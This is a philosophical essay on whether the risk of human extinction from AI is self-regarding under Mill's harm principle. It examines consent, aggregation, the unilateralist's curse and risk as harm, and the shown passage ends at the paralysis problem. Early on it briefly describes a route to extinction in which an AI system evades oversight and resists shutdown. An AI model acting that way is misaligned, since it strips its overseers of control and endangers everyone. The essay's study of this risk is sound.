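# Whether a Risk of Human Extinction Can Count as Self-Regarding

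## Mill's principle and the question it raises about extinction

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over a competent adult, against that adult's will, only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good is not reason enough. This rule is called the harm principle. Mill was thinking of individuals, and in ordinary cases one person takes a risk that doesn't endanger anyone else, whereas a risk of human extinction endangers everyone.

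Suppose everyone on Earth is aboard one boat, and some of them want to gamble on a quicker route through rapids that might sink it. If it sinks, the gamblers drown with everyone else. Is the gamble humanity's own business, as a climb is a mountaineer's own business, or are some of the people aboard imposing a risk on the others?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical question. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post that accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The developers' own lives are among those at stake, so "our" could support either answer.

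AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills every human being. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes: people turn very powerful AI into a weapon, or they lose control of a system that evades oversight and resists attempts to shut it down. Nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100, which could fall far short of extinction. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and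 10% if it is rapid. Individual estimates vary much more. Scribner cites the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Estimates differ partly because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

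### What the principle protects

Mill counted the "moral coercion of public opinion" as a form of force, so his rule forbids a society to punish people for choices that concern only themselves, whether by law or by organised disapproval. Those who think a neighbour is making a terrible mistake may still argue, persuade and plead.

Mill applied the principle only to people in the maturity of their faculties, which excludes children. He also excluded whole societies that he called "backward", for which he was ready to accept despotism. Anyone who applies the principle to humanity as a whole has to drop the second exclusion.

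Mill's reasons matter here as much as the rule. He argued that people do better over a lifetime when others leave them to run their own affairs, and he did not appeal to abstract rights. He thought this because a grown person cares more than anyone else about their own welfare and knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders who overrule that person rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. These reasons are about individuals, and it isn't obvious that they carry over to a species. The staff of an AI company don't know what eight billion strangers would put up with in the way they know their own minds.

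From this Mill derives a sphere of conduct in which society has at most an indirect interest. It consists of conduct that affects only the person who acts, and conduct that affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". In the first case, "only" means "directly, and in the first instance", because almost anything a person does will eventually affect someone else.

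The consensual part is not self-regarding in the strict sense. A boxer who breaks an opponent's nose has done something to someone else, but on Mill's view society should not stop the bout, because the opponent agreed to it. The political philosopher Ben Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, complains that readers of Mill have focused on self-regarding conduct and neglected this second part, which may well be the larger one. Commentators usually contrast "self-regarding" with "other-regarding", but Mill never used that word, and it suggests conduct that affects only other people, when much conduct also affects the person who acts. Saunders therefore prefers "non-self-regarding" for any conduct that directly affects other people, whether or not it also affects the person who acts. The term suits the boat example, since a gambler who might drown along with everyone else is still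 doing something to them.

Some critics think the self-regarding part of the sphere is empty. James Fitzjames Stephen, a contemporary of Mill, called the distinction unfounded because every act affects other people somehow. The usual reply is that an act is other-regarding only if it damages other people's interests, not if it merely affects them. Mill's own example is drunkenness. He thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, because others depend on that duty. Mill draws the line at definite damage to others or a "definite risk" of it. Saunders points out that even if Stephen were right, the consensual part of the sphere would still stand, because an act that harms only willing people doesn't need to be self-regarding to fall within it. So the question about extinction would remain even if no act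 were purely private.

The question remains even though extinction is fatal, because Mill makes no exception for risks that look foolish or might kill. He considers a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, a passer-by may pull them back, since liberty consists in doing what one desires and nobody desires to fall into the river. But where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger", only the person who would run the risk can judge whether the reason for crossing is good enough. Others may warn them, but may not hold back an adult who has understood the warning and still wants to cross. If humanity stood to advanced AI as that person stands to the bridge, people who fear AI would be entitled to warn humanity of the danger but not to stop it from taking the risk.

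### What turns on the answer

Seat-belt laws and drug laws are standard examples of paternalism, which means interfering with a person against their will for that person's own good. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, emphasizes that whoever interferes does so, or defends doing so, on the grounds that the person will be better off or safer. The same act can therefore be paternalistic or not, depending on the reason for it. A police officer who stops a driver acts paternalistically if the reason is the driver's own safety, but not if it is to protect pedestrians.

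Suppose a law forbids anyone to build AI systems beyond a certain level of capability. If extinction risk is self-regarding, the law is like a seat-belt rule for the whole species, because it protects people from themselves. Under Mill's principle, that is not a permissible ground for force, so the law's supporters would need some special defence of it.

Such a defence is possible. In an earlier essay, *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is the utilitarian argument that interfering with people for their own good usually makes them worse off. Dworkin replies that an argument of this kind can create only a presumption against paternalism, which high enough stakes can override. The second argument rests on the value of free choice itself, and Dworkin thinks that even this leaves room for some paternalistic laws.

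Mill himself also made an exception for contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. He approved of the law's refusal to enforce them because the seller gives up all later freedom in a single act, and the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Extinction would end all later choice too, so a supporter of the ban might use the same argument. But the argument is weak, because the person on the bridge may also lose every later choice, and Mill lets that person walk on.

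If the risk is not self-regarding, and the people exposed to it have not all agreed, the ban needs no more special defence than laws against drunk driving. It could still be a bad law, because Mill says that damage to others, or the probability of it, is necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. A candidate who wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, for example, and society rightly does not intervene. A government considering the ban would have to ask ordinary policy questions, such as whether it could work and what its drawbacks would be, including the loss of any good the forbidden systems might have done. The developers could contest every one of these points, but they could not end the discussion by replying that they are risking their own lives.

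Real laws will often have both effects, because stopping a reckless project protects the people who work on it along with everybody else. Saunders points out, as other scholars of Mill do, that strictly speaking the harm principle restricts the reasons for interfering and does not sort acts into permitted and forbidden ones. So a ban does not become illegitimate because it also protects the people taking the risk, but their protection can't count as a reason for it.

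### Three claims in one sentence

"Humanity is only risking itself" sounds like one thought. It can make at least three different claims:

1. Each person who accepts the risk is making a choice about their own life.
2. Humanity is a single agent, and it is choosing for itself.
3. All the members of humanity have agreed to take the risk.

People can easily slide from one of these claims to another. Someone may begin with "it's my life", hear that other people's lives are at stake too, and switch to "it's our species". If asked who decided this for the species, they may say that people obviously want the technology. Each reply makes a different claim that needs its own evidence, so a test of the whole idea has to take the claims one at a time.

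The claim about individual choices would make each person's acceptance of the gamble self-regarding in Mill's sense. A developer who accepts a 10% chance of death would then resemble the person on the bridge, but the comparison depends on whether anyone else is exposed. The first step of the test is therefore to find who else is exposed when one person accepts the risk. The second is to decide whether the chance of harm to those others is definite enough to count. A developer might admit that strangers are exposed but maintain that the danger to them is too remote or speculative to count as harm.

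The claim that humanity is one agent would also put the gamble in the same part of the sphere, but by enlarging the self. A "group agent" is a collective with aims, beliefs and a way of deciding that belong to it as a whole, as a company or a state may have. If humanity were a group agent, a risk to all human beings could be a risk that the agent runs with its own life, even though some of its members would rather not take it. The step on this claim covers whether humanity can act or consent as one.

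Mill gives some reason to be suspicious of anyone who speaks of "our" risk while deciding for people who had no say. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty* he remarks that "self-government" is a misleading phrase, because in practice it means the government "of each by all the rest". Later he warns against people who claim the freedom to act as they like for somebody else on the pretext that the other person's affairs are their own. He had husbands and fathers in mind, but the pattern is the same. Mill did extend liberty to groups, but only in matters that their members settle by mutual agreement and that affect nobody else.

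Someone who claims that everyone has agreed, by contrast, concedes that the gamblers are doing something to other people and relies on the consensual part of the sphere to excuse it. Under Mill's conditions, the consent must be free and undeceived, and it must come from everyone the conduct affects. The relevant step of the test is to count consent where people disagree and to ask whether anything weaker than actual agreement could replace it.

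Universal consent would be enough to protect the gamble, but it would not show that humanity had acted as a single agent, so the last two claims remain distinct. Saunders considers whether consent makes people joint agents in smaller groups, and doubts that it does in general. Two people doing something together is different from one person letting the other do it. Only a small fraction of humanity builds advanced AI, and the rest would at most be letting it happen.

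Saunders would go further and revise Mill's principle so that the only good reason for interfering with anyone's liberty is to prevent harm to which the person harmed has not consented, whether that person is the one acting or someone else. This revision fits Mill's example of the unsafe bridge better than Mill's own wording does, because a person who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe has not consented to the fall. It would also simplify the question about extinction, because the answer would depend almost entirely on whether the people who might die have consented to the risk, and much less on whether humanity counts as one self.

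Even if all three claims fail, some people would gladly accept the risk for what AI might bring them, and a ban would stop them along with everyone else. The last step of the test is to ask whether the ban treats these people paternalistically, even if it protects everyone else in the ordinary way.

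## Finding who is exposed when one person accepts the risk

A developer of advanced AI might say, "I have looked at the odds, I think the prize is worth it, and I'm prepared to die if I'm wrong." Nobody is entitled to stop the developer from thinking this. Acting on it is another matter, for reasons that anyone can go through in the first person:

1. I may accept a risk to my own life.
2. This risk cannot reach me without reaching everyone else.
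3. So if I act on my acceptance, I expose everyone else too.
4. I do not have everyone else's acceptance.
5. So my act exposes people to a risk that they have not accepted.

This is an argument about aggregation. Permission to gamble with one life does not amount to permission to gamble with all of them. Step 3 excludes the act from the self-regarding part of Mill's protected sphere, and step 4 excludes it from the part that rests on consent.

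The argument does not apply to mountaineers, because step 2 is false of a climb. A climber can fall without anyone else falling, and the neighbours can decline the risk by staying at home. Two climbers on one rope share a risk, but both have agreed to it, so the climb is joint conduct. If the route crosses loose rock above a village, the climber may still accept the chance of a fall, but cannot accept the chance of a rockslide on the villagers' behalf. Likewise, nobody can accept a risk of extinction on everyone else's behalf. It is an indivisible risk, meaning that it falls on everyone or no one, so nobody can take or decline it alone.

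For extinction in the strict sense, step 2 is true by definition, because a catastrophe that spared people who had moved away or built a good shelter would not be extinction. Lesser AI disasters might be partly divisible, and a developer who wanted to keep the comparison with the climber would have to explain how people who refuse the risk could avoid it. Step 3 concerns acts rather than attitudes, so someone who would love to take the gamble but builds nothing exposes nobody. A defender of the developers can therefore seriously contest only step 4, by arguing that people have agreed after all.

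Because the risk is indivisible, people who are willing to take it are also at a disadvantage. They can't take it without exposing others, so anyone who stops it to protect those others also stops the willing from taking it. Whether that is paternalism needs separate discussion.

### How small the actor's own share is

If an act adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in a world of 8 billion people, it adds 8,000 expected deaths. The act will kill either everybody or nobody, but the expected number of deaths lets us compare risks that differ in both likelihood and size. The actor's own share of that number is a millionth of a death, and the rest falls on other people.

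A climb with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the climber is a thousand times more dangerous to that person than the act with the extinction risk. But the climb carries only a thousandth of an expected death, while the act carries 8,000. An act that looks very safe to the person deciding on it can therefore be eight million times worse in expected deaths than a dangerous climb, even if we count only people who are alive now.

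This weakens Mill's case for leaving the decision to the person who acts. He trusted adults with their own lives because they know and care most about them, but here that reason applies to only one of the eight billion lives at stake. In personal matters, Mill wrote, "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences". By that standard, a climber can decide whether to risk a climb, but the decision to accept an extinction risk ought to rest with everybody.

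Having most people on the developer's side doesn't help much. If 90% of humanity accepted the risk, 800 million people would still face it without having agreed to it, and if 99.9% accepted it, 8 million would. Some of these people would have refused, and others would be small children or people who had never heard of the matter.

Suppose each of the world's 8 billion people independently has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing the risk. The chance that everyone accepts is then (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹), or about 0.03%. For an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be as low as one in 11.5 billion. People's attitudes are not really independent, and a close enough correlation would make unanimity likelier. But the calculation is unnecessary once someone has objected, and the researcher who left Anthropic publicly accused developers of "gambling with our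 lives."

People often wrongly infer "we accept it" from "each of us could accept it for himself". This confuses what people could do with what they have done, and each person's separate choice with a choice made by all of them together. Every resident of a block of flats may paint their own front door red, but it doesn't follow that the residents have agreed to paint the building red, still less that one of them may do it. The inference is even worse for an indivisible risk, because nobody can take such a risk just for himself, and each of us could accept only our own share of it.

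### Why the most optimistic developer decides

The discussion so far has assumed one actor, but several developers might be able to build a dangerous system, and one launch could be enough. Suppose there are ten developers, and each independently has a 10% chance of launching. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one launches is about 65%, even though each developer will probably hold back.

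Each of the ten adds only about four percentage points to the chance of a launch, because the other nine alone produce a 61% chance. Each could therefore also say that their own decision hardly matters, but if all ten act on that reasoning, nobody takes responsibility for the combined 65% chance. That figure assumes the decisions are independent. Developers who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which lowers the chance towards 10%. Fear of losing a race could raise it by making each of them more willing to launch.

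Small risks also accumulate. A thousand separate acts that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction together create a risk of about one in a thousand. That is roughly 8 million expected deaths, though nobody decided to take a risk of that size.

A developer who launches while nine others hold back is probably the one with the highest opinion of the project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can undertake an initiative that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the initiative is good for the world, but can only estimate its value, with random error. If the initiative is in fact bad, most members will see that, but it goes ahead anyway if just one of them overestimates its value by enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's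 curse.

In their model, the true value of the initiative is *V*, and each agent estimates it as *V* plus an independent error. *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*. The chance that one agent mistakes a bad initiative for a good one is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes this mistake about 16% of the time. Each agent's chance of error stays the same as more agents are added, but the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

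The most optimistic judge decides for everyone because the outcome depends on whether *anyone* acts, which makes the group's highest estimate decisive however accurate the average is. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, even as its average tends to get closer to it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates an object wins it and pays too much.

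Every agent in the model is trying to do good, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so a developer's sincerity does not solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

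Agents can lift the curse by pooling what they know, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also discount their own enthusiasm by asking what the initiative is probably worth if they are the most enthusiastic person in the group. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. Agents can also hold a majority vote, which in effect follows the median judge, so one large overestimate no longer decides the outcome. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something similar by consensus when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together.

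A vote among ten developers would still leave out everyone else exposed to the risk. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which two of the three agents able to undertake an initiative favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They say it might then be morally better to give everyone affected a vote, though they leave the question open. They add that a vote among those able to act may be skewed from the start. Some people lack the ability to carry out a project precisely because they thought it a bad idea and never prepared for it. Anyone who declined to build advanced AI because it looked too dangerous would have no say in whether to launch it.

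The past success of unilateral action is weak evidence about gambles with human extinction. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, relies heavily on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes may be more memorable, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. For extinction, a better answer is that the historical record can't contain an initiative that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to keep it.

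The curse also works in reverse, which is a difficulty for anyone who insists on universal acceptance. When any member of a group can *block* an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, and the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If all 8 billion people had a veto, someone would block almost any project, including very good ones.

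Unanimity is a terrible way to find out whether a project is good for humanity, but step 4 of the aggregation argument concerns whether a person may refuse the risk. People may refuse to have their lives gambled with even if they are wrong about AI, just as homeowners may refuse to sell even if they are wrong about the housing market. Perhaps some rule short of unanimity can bind a divided group, but it would need its own defence, and one developer's acceptance is certainly not such a rule.

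### Whether everything affects other people anyway

A defender of the developers might reply that this argument proves too much, and appeal to James Fitzjames Stephen's objection that no act is self-regarding.

Stephen, a lawyer and later a judge, published *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* as a book in 1873, according to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993). Stephen compared Mill's distinction to one between "acts which happen in time and acts which happen in space", in a passage that Saunders quotes. Every act happens in both, so the comparison implies that Mill's distinction can't divide acts into two groups.

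If Stephen was right and there is no self-regarding category, the developers cannot claim its protection. As Liberty Fund describes his method, Stephen rejected any simple principle of liberty and weighed the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion case by case. A project that might kill everyone would be unlikely to escape compulsion under that method.

But Stephen was probably wrong, and Mill had already raised the objection himself. He imagines critics saying that "no person is an entirely isolated being", and that people who ruin their health or waste their money hurt those who depend on them and may set a bad example. Mill grants most of this but answers that such harm reaches other people only indirectly. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* quotes him as saying that what affects a person "may affect others through himself".

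That phrase suggests checking whether the harm to others would disappear if the person who acts were unharmed. A family grieving over a climber's fall would have nothing to grieve about if the climber had come home unhurt. But if the developer of a lethal AI system somehow survived it, everyone else would still die. Their deaths don't depend on the developer's, so the harm to them is direct in the sense that matters to Mill.

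The developer might object that the harm isn't direct, because so much has to happen between building a system and human extinction. Other people may deploy the system or fail to supervise it, and the system itself does the killing. Some scholars read Mill as allowing interference only with the immediate cause of a harm, most recently Mark Tunick in 2024. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* answers Tunick with Mill's own examples. Mill would punish someone who instigates a killing, if the killing follows and is probably connected to the instigation. He would also punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though it is criminals who commit the crimes. In a letter of 1868 he called for greater efforts against people who receive stolen goods, since there could be no professional thieves without them. The maker of a dangerous AI system is surely no further from the harm than a receiver of stolen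 goods is from the burglary.

A developer could also argue that a one-in-a-million risk, spread over the whole world, is one of the "merely contingent" injuries that Mill says society should put up with. These come from conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and does no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual" other than the person who acts. But with extinction we know exactly who would die, and the only doubt is whether it will happen. With most risks that a factory or a road imposes on the public, we can be fairly sure that somebody will die but can't say who. Mill's reason for tolerance doesn't carry over either, because he calls these injuries an inconvenience that society "can afford to bear", and no society can bear its own extinction. This leaves open whether such a small chance is definite enough to count as harm at all.

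The political theorist J. C. Rees gave the usual reply to Stephen, that only effects on other people's *interests* count. This leaves much room for liberty, because many things bother us without setting back our interests. Ten (1980) argues in *Mill on Liberty* that, for Mill, other people's disgust or moral disapproval is never in itself a good reason to interfere with my conduct. Saunders adds the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that, on Mill's view, we have no interest in being spared the distress of hearing our convictions challenged.

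Under Rees's distinction, someone who can't stand the idea of machines that write poetry has no claim against the people who build them, but someone who doesn't want to be killed by AI does. Saunders notes that Rees's reply is incomplete without an account of people's interests, but it is hard to imagine an account that leaves out staying alive. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* finds two main elements in Mill's idea of harm, which are bodily injury and the breaking of rules that a society needs in order to survive. Extinction bears on both because it would kill everyone and leave no society.

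The gamble isn't self-regarding even if it is good for people on balance, because a large benefit to strangers is also an effect on their interests. A developer could argue that advanced AI might cure diseases, and that for nearly everyone this outweighs a small chance of death. Saunders raises the general problem of acts that both harm and benefit the same person and leaves it unsolved, but no solution would make the gamble self-regarding. The benefits only give the developer an argument for the gamble once everyone agrees that it is other people's business. They also aren't equally good for everyone, since a person with a year to live might gain from the gamble while a healthy ten-year-old might lose.

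The developer's gamble is non-self-regarding under Saunders's distinction, as the conduct in the boat example was, because it endangers other people as well as the developer.

Saunders considers defining a self-regarding act as one that *primarily* affects the person who commits it. He rejects this definition because society may obviously prevent a serious harm to others even if the act affects that person more. The developer's act wouldn't be self-regarding under this definition anyway, because the developer faces the same risk as any one stranger, and that risk is negligible compared with the risk to all the strangers together.

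Extinction risk therefore falls outside the self-regarding category whether we draw the line using Mill's "directly", Rees's interests or Saunders's definition. Mill's main worry about majorities doesn't apply to it either. He thought the public is as likely to be wrong as right when it judges what is good for somebody else. He trusted it more on conduct that affects its own members, because then people only have to judge their own interests. People who object to being put at risk of death are judging their own interests.

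### Whether "others" includes people in other countries

Suppose a developer works in one country and most of the people at risk live elsewhere. Mill's principle allows society to prevent harm to "others", but Saunders (2022), in *Harm to What Others?*, finds that Mill never settled whether these include people outside that society. On a strong reading, a society may restrict liberty only to defend itself, not to protect outsiders. On a weaker reading, any society may prevent non-consensual harm to anyone.

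Mill's words offer some support for the strong reading. In the passage Ten quotes, Mill says that mankind may interfere with the liberty of "any of their number" only for "self-protection". He also defended the Mormons of his day against people who wanted to send an expedition to suppress polygamy. Though he strongly disapproved of polygamy, he did not think that people thousands of miles away, with no part in the matter, could demand an end to it. But elsewhere he supported humanitarian intervention abroad and laws against cruelty to animals, which Saunders takes as signs that he held only the weaker view.

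Mill's defence of the Mormons would not protect a nation of enthusiasts who wanted to take the AI gamble without interference from other countries. Mill defended the Mormons on the conditions that they commit no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave. The enthusiasts may not intend any aggression, but foreigners would die if the gamble went wrong. A dissatisfied citizen could leave the country but would still face the risk. Since the gamble endangers members of every other society, each society could restrain the enthusiasts in self-defence, which even the strong reading allows.

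The two readings differ over how much harm a government may count. Take a country of 80 million people and the act that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. On the strong reading, its government could count only the 80 expected deaths in that country, and might conclude that they don't justify a costly ban. On the weaker reading, it could count all 8,000 expected deaths worldwide.

The two readings differ even more over what the enthusiasts' own government may do. If every one of its citizens had freely accepted the gamble, only foreigners would be at risk without their consent. Under the strong reading, the government would then have no ground for stopping its developers, however many foreigners objected. Foreign governments would have a ground but perhaps no means short of war. This is a good reason to prefer the weaker reading here, since otherwise the principle would forbid action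 by the only government that could easily prevent the harm.

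## Deciding whether a small chance of extinction counts as harm to others

A developer may grant that the gamble puts everyone at risk and still deny that it harms anyone. The developer could argue that being exposed to a chance of death is different from dying, and that nobody will have lost anything if the system turns out to be safe.

Mill doesn't accept this defence in general. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that a "definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public takes conduct out of "the province of liberty" and into that of morality or law. So the policeman who is drunk on duty presumably deserves punishment even if no burglar takes advantage of it.

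The danger on the unsafe bridge also falls short of certainty, yet there Mill leaves the decision to the walker once somebody has given a warning. That makes sense when the person who wants to cross is also the one in danger. Suppose instead that someone wants to drive a heavy lorry across while a family is having a picnic underneath. The family may be as likely to die as the driver, but they don't share the driver's reasons for crossing, so the driver can't decide for them that those reasons justify the risk. The same probability of death can therefore justify a barrier when the picnickers are in danger, even if it justifies only a warning when the walker alone is.

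"Definite" still has to exclude some risks, or anyone could justify stopping any activity by imagining a disaster. Mill recognized this danger when he argued that governments are far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

### What makes a risk definite

A risk might be definite because somebody knows its probability, how the harm would come about, or who the victim would be.

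If a risk must have a known probability to be "definite", AI extinction risk doesn't qualify, since nobody can calculate its probability. But hardly any other risk would qualify either. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice or coins that we suppose to be fair. Even when an expert gives an exact figure, the expert may be wrong. Nobody in 1859 could have said how much likelier a burglary became when a policeman was drunk, and Mill would have punished the policeman anyway. Requiring a known probability would also reward ignorance, since a developer who ran no safety tests would have more freedom than one who ran many and measured a 3% failure rate.

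A subtler objection is that disputed probabilities may reflect only our ignorance, not a real danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous. It isn't, so there is no risk of poisoning. Advanced AI might be just as harmless. But it would still be wrong to put a snake in a stranger's pram without knowing whether it was poisonous. Hansson imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If somebody then pointed it at your head and asked to pull the trigger, you could still reasonably refuse. High stakes can justify reopening a question we would otherwise treat as settled, so we should need less evidence to call a risk "definite" when the possible damage is very great.

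Requiring an identifiable mechanism fits Mill's own examples better. Mill thought that most people should be free to get drunk, but that someone convicted of violence while drunk could be penalised merely for getting drunk again. The penalty rests on evidence of a specific way this person's drinking could lead to someone else's injury, rather than on a calculated probability.

Mill's contrast between a definite risk and a "merely contingent" injury supports the same conclusion. His contingent injuries come largely from people who neglect themselves and so become less useful to society, which has no right to their usefulness. A low probability of something terrible is very different from this.

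Both routes from AI to human extinction described earlier, misuse as a weapon and loss of control, are mechanisms in this sense. Critics can accept the early steps and reject the last one, since a system might evade its operators without being able to kill everybody. A mechanism can also be clear but very improbable, as when a kettle starts a fire that destroys a city. So each step needs some evidence, and the whole chain must be likely enough to matter.

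Nobody can get that evidence by watching an extinction happen, but we can know of some effects without observing them. Hansson notes that if you pour a little hot water into a lake, no measurement will detect the change, but we know from elementary physics that the lake is warmer. Hansson also argues that governments may restrict a suspect chemical before the evidence is good enough for a textbook, provided that scientists judge that evidence with their usual care. A government could treat AI the same way, and it would not have to show that every system it forbade would have been lethal. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* observes that a law may need to prohibit a whole type of act that tends to cause harm, even though some acts of that type are harmless.

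The demand for an identifiable victim comes from Mill's phrase "assignable individual", but an example in Hansson's paper shows why it can't be a general requirement. Two factories each expose a thousand people to a different chemical. The first chemical gives 0.5% of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the five victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen people fall ill, ten of whom would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which five are the victims. It would be absurd to regulate only the first factory. Mill avoids this result by including definite risks "to the public". Extinction would count as harm to others even if victims had to be identifiable, because everyone alive would be a victim.

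But being able to name the victims doesn't make each person's complaint large. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, asks whether an act can be justified to each person separately, and doesn't let many trivial complaints together outweigh one serious complaint. In one case, a government can avert a catastrophe only by causing a known man in Florida to lose his leg or by releasing dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, a person with an unidentified genetic predisposition. Steuwer thinks that this person has a full complaint against certain death, and that the government should choose Florida. But if a roulette wheel picked the victim at random, each Californian would face only a one-in-40-million chance of death, and Steuwer would allow the government to choose California.

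Steuwer's approach is awkward for anyone who relies on expected deaths. An act that adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person a very small complaint, and on this approach eight billion such complaints might not outweigh the complaint of one sick person who needs what the AI could provide. Someone who refuses to add up complaints in this way should probably concede that a single act with so small a risk may be permissible.

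Current estimates of AI risk are much higher than the levels usually proposed as negligible. Hansson reports that proposed limits below which a risk of death needs no attention are usually one in 100,000 or one in a million, and rarely above one in 10,000. Hansson adds that people accept risks at these levels, which doesn't make them acceptable. If the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey is right about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's people, an average person's chance of dying in one is at least one in 500 with slow AI progress and one in 100 with rapid progress. Each person has a serious complaint about a risk of that size, even without adding in anyone else's.

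### Whether a risk wrongs anyone if nothing happens

Suppose the developer launches the system and all goes well. Bowen (2022) discusses a simpler case in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*. Shooter creeps into a housemate's room and plays Russian roulette with her while she sleeps. The gun doesn't fire, and Shooter never does it again. Bowen assumes that Shooter's act matters morally and asks whether it matters because it harmed the sleeper.

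In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that imposing a risk can itself be a harm because it can set back a person's interest in autonomy. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek admits that some risks don't do this. For example, a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to somebody who lives and works in a city.

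Bowen replies that the sleeper isn't choosing anything, so it's hard to say which option Shooter takes from her. It would also be wrong to play Russian roulette with a baby, who has no autonomy to lose. Another argument is against any theory on which risk is itself a harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm, and each risk counts in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 150 units and the second 125. But surely they have suffered the same harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein suggests that the harm of the risk is absorbed into the harm of the shock when it comes. Bowen objects that nobody has given a good reason why the harm of the risk should vanish at exactly that point.

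Bowen seems to be right about harm, and the autonomy theory fits extinction particularly poorly. People who don't know about an extinction risk can carry on with all their plans, and they lose no options unless the disaster happens.

But an act can wrong someone without harming them. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) argue that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk morally wrongs that person whatever the consequences. Bowen reports that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson sees the appeal of a right against risks of harm but thinks we have no such right. The roulette case supports Adar and Perry. If the sleeper found out, she could reasonably resent what Shooter did, and he could not defend it by saying that the chamber was empty. Thomson's position looks better when we consider all the small risks that decent people impose on others every day.

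Mill's principle doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. It allows society to use power to *prevent* harm, and whoever grabs Shooter's arm is trying to prevent a death, even if the chamber turns out to be empty. It also matters little if Thomson is right about rights, because *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues persuasively that Mill counted some things as harms even though they violate nobody's rights.

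The dispute matters more in negligence law, where, as Adar and Perry complain, a person exposed to a risk can't sue unless the harm occurs. No claim over a risk of extinction could ever succeed under that rule, because until extinction happens there is no harm to sue over, and afterwards nobody is left to sue.

Some of Mill's milder remedies have the same weakness. Mill opposed a ban on poisons because they have innocent and useful purposes, as AI does. He suggested that sellers record each buyer's name and purpose, so that nobody could easily misuse a poison undetected. A register of AI developers might help a government to intervene early, but the threat of detection afterwards is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to investigate.

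### Why people may drive without asking everyone

If we may never expose others to a risk without their consent, nobody may drive, burn coal or run a factory, because each of these slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

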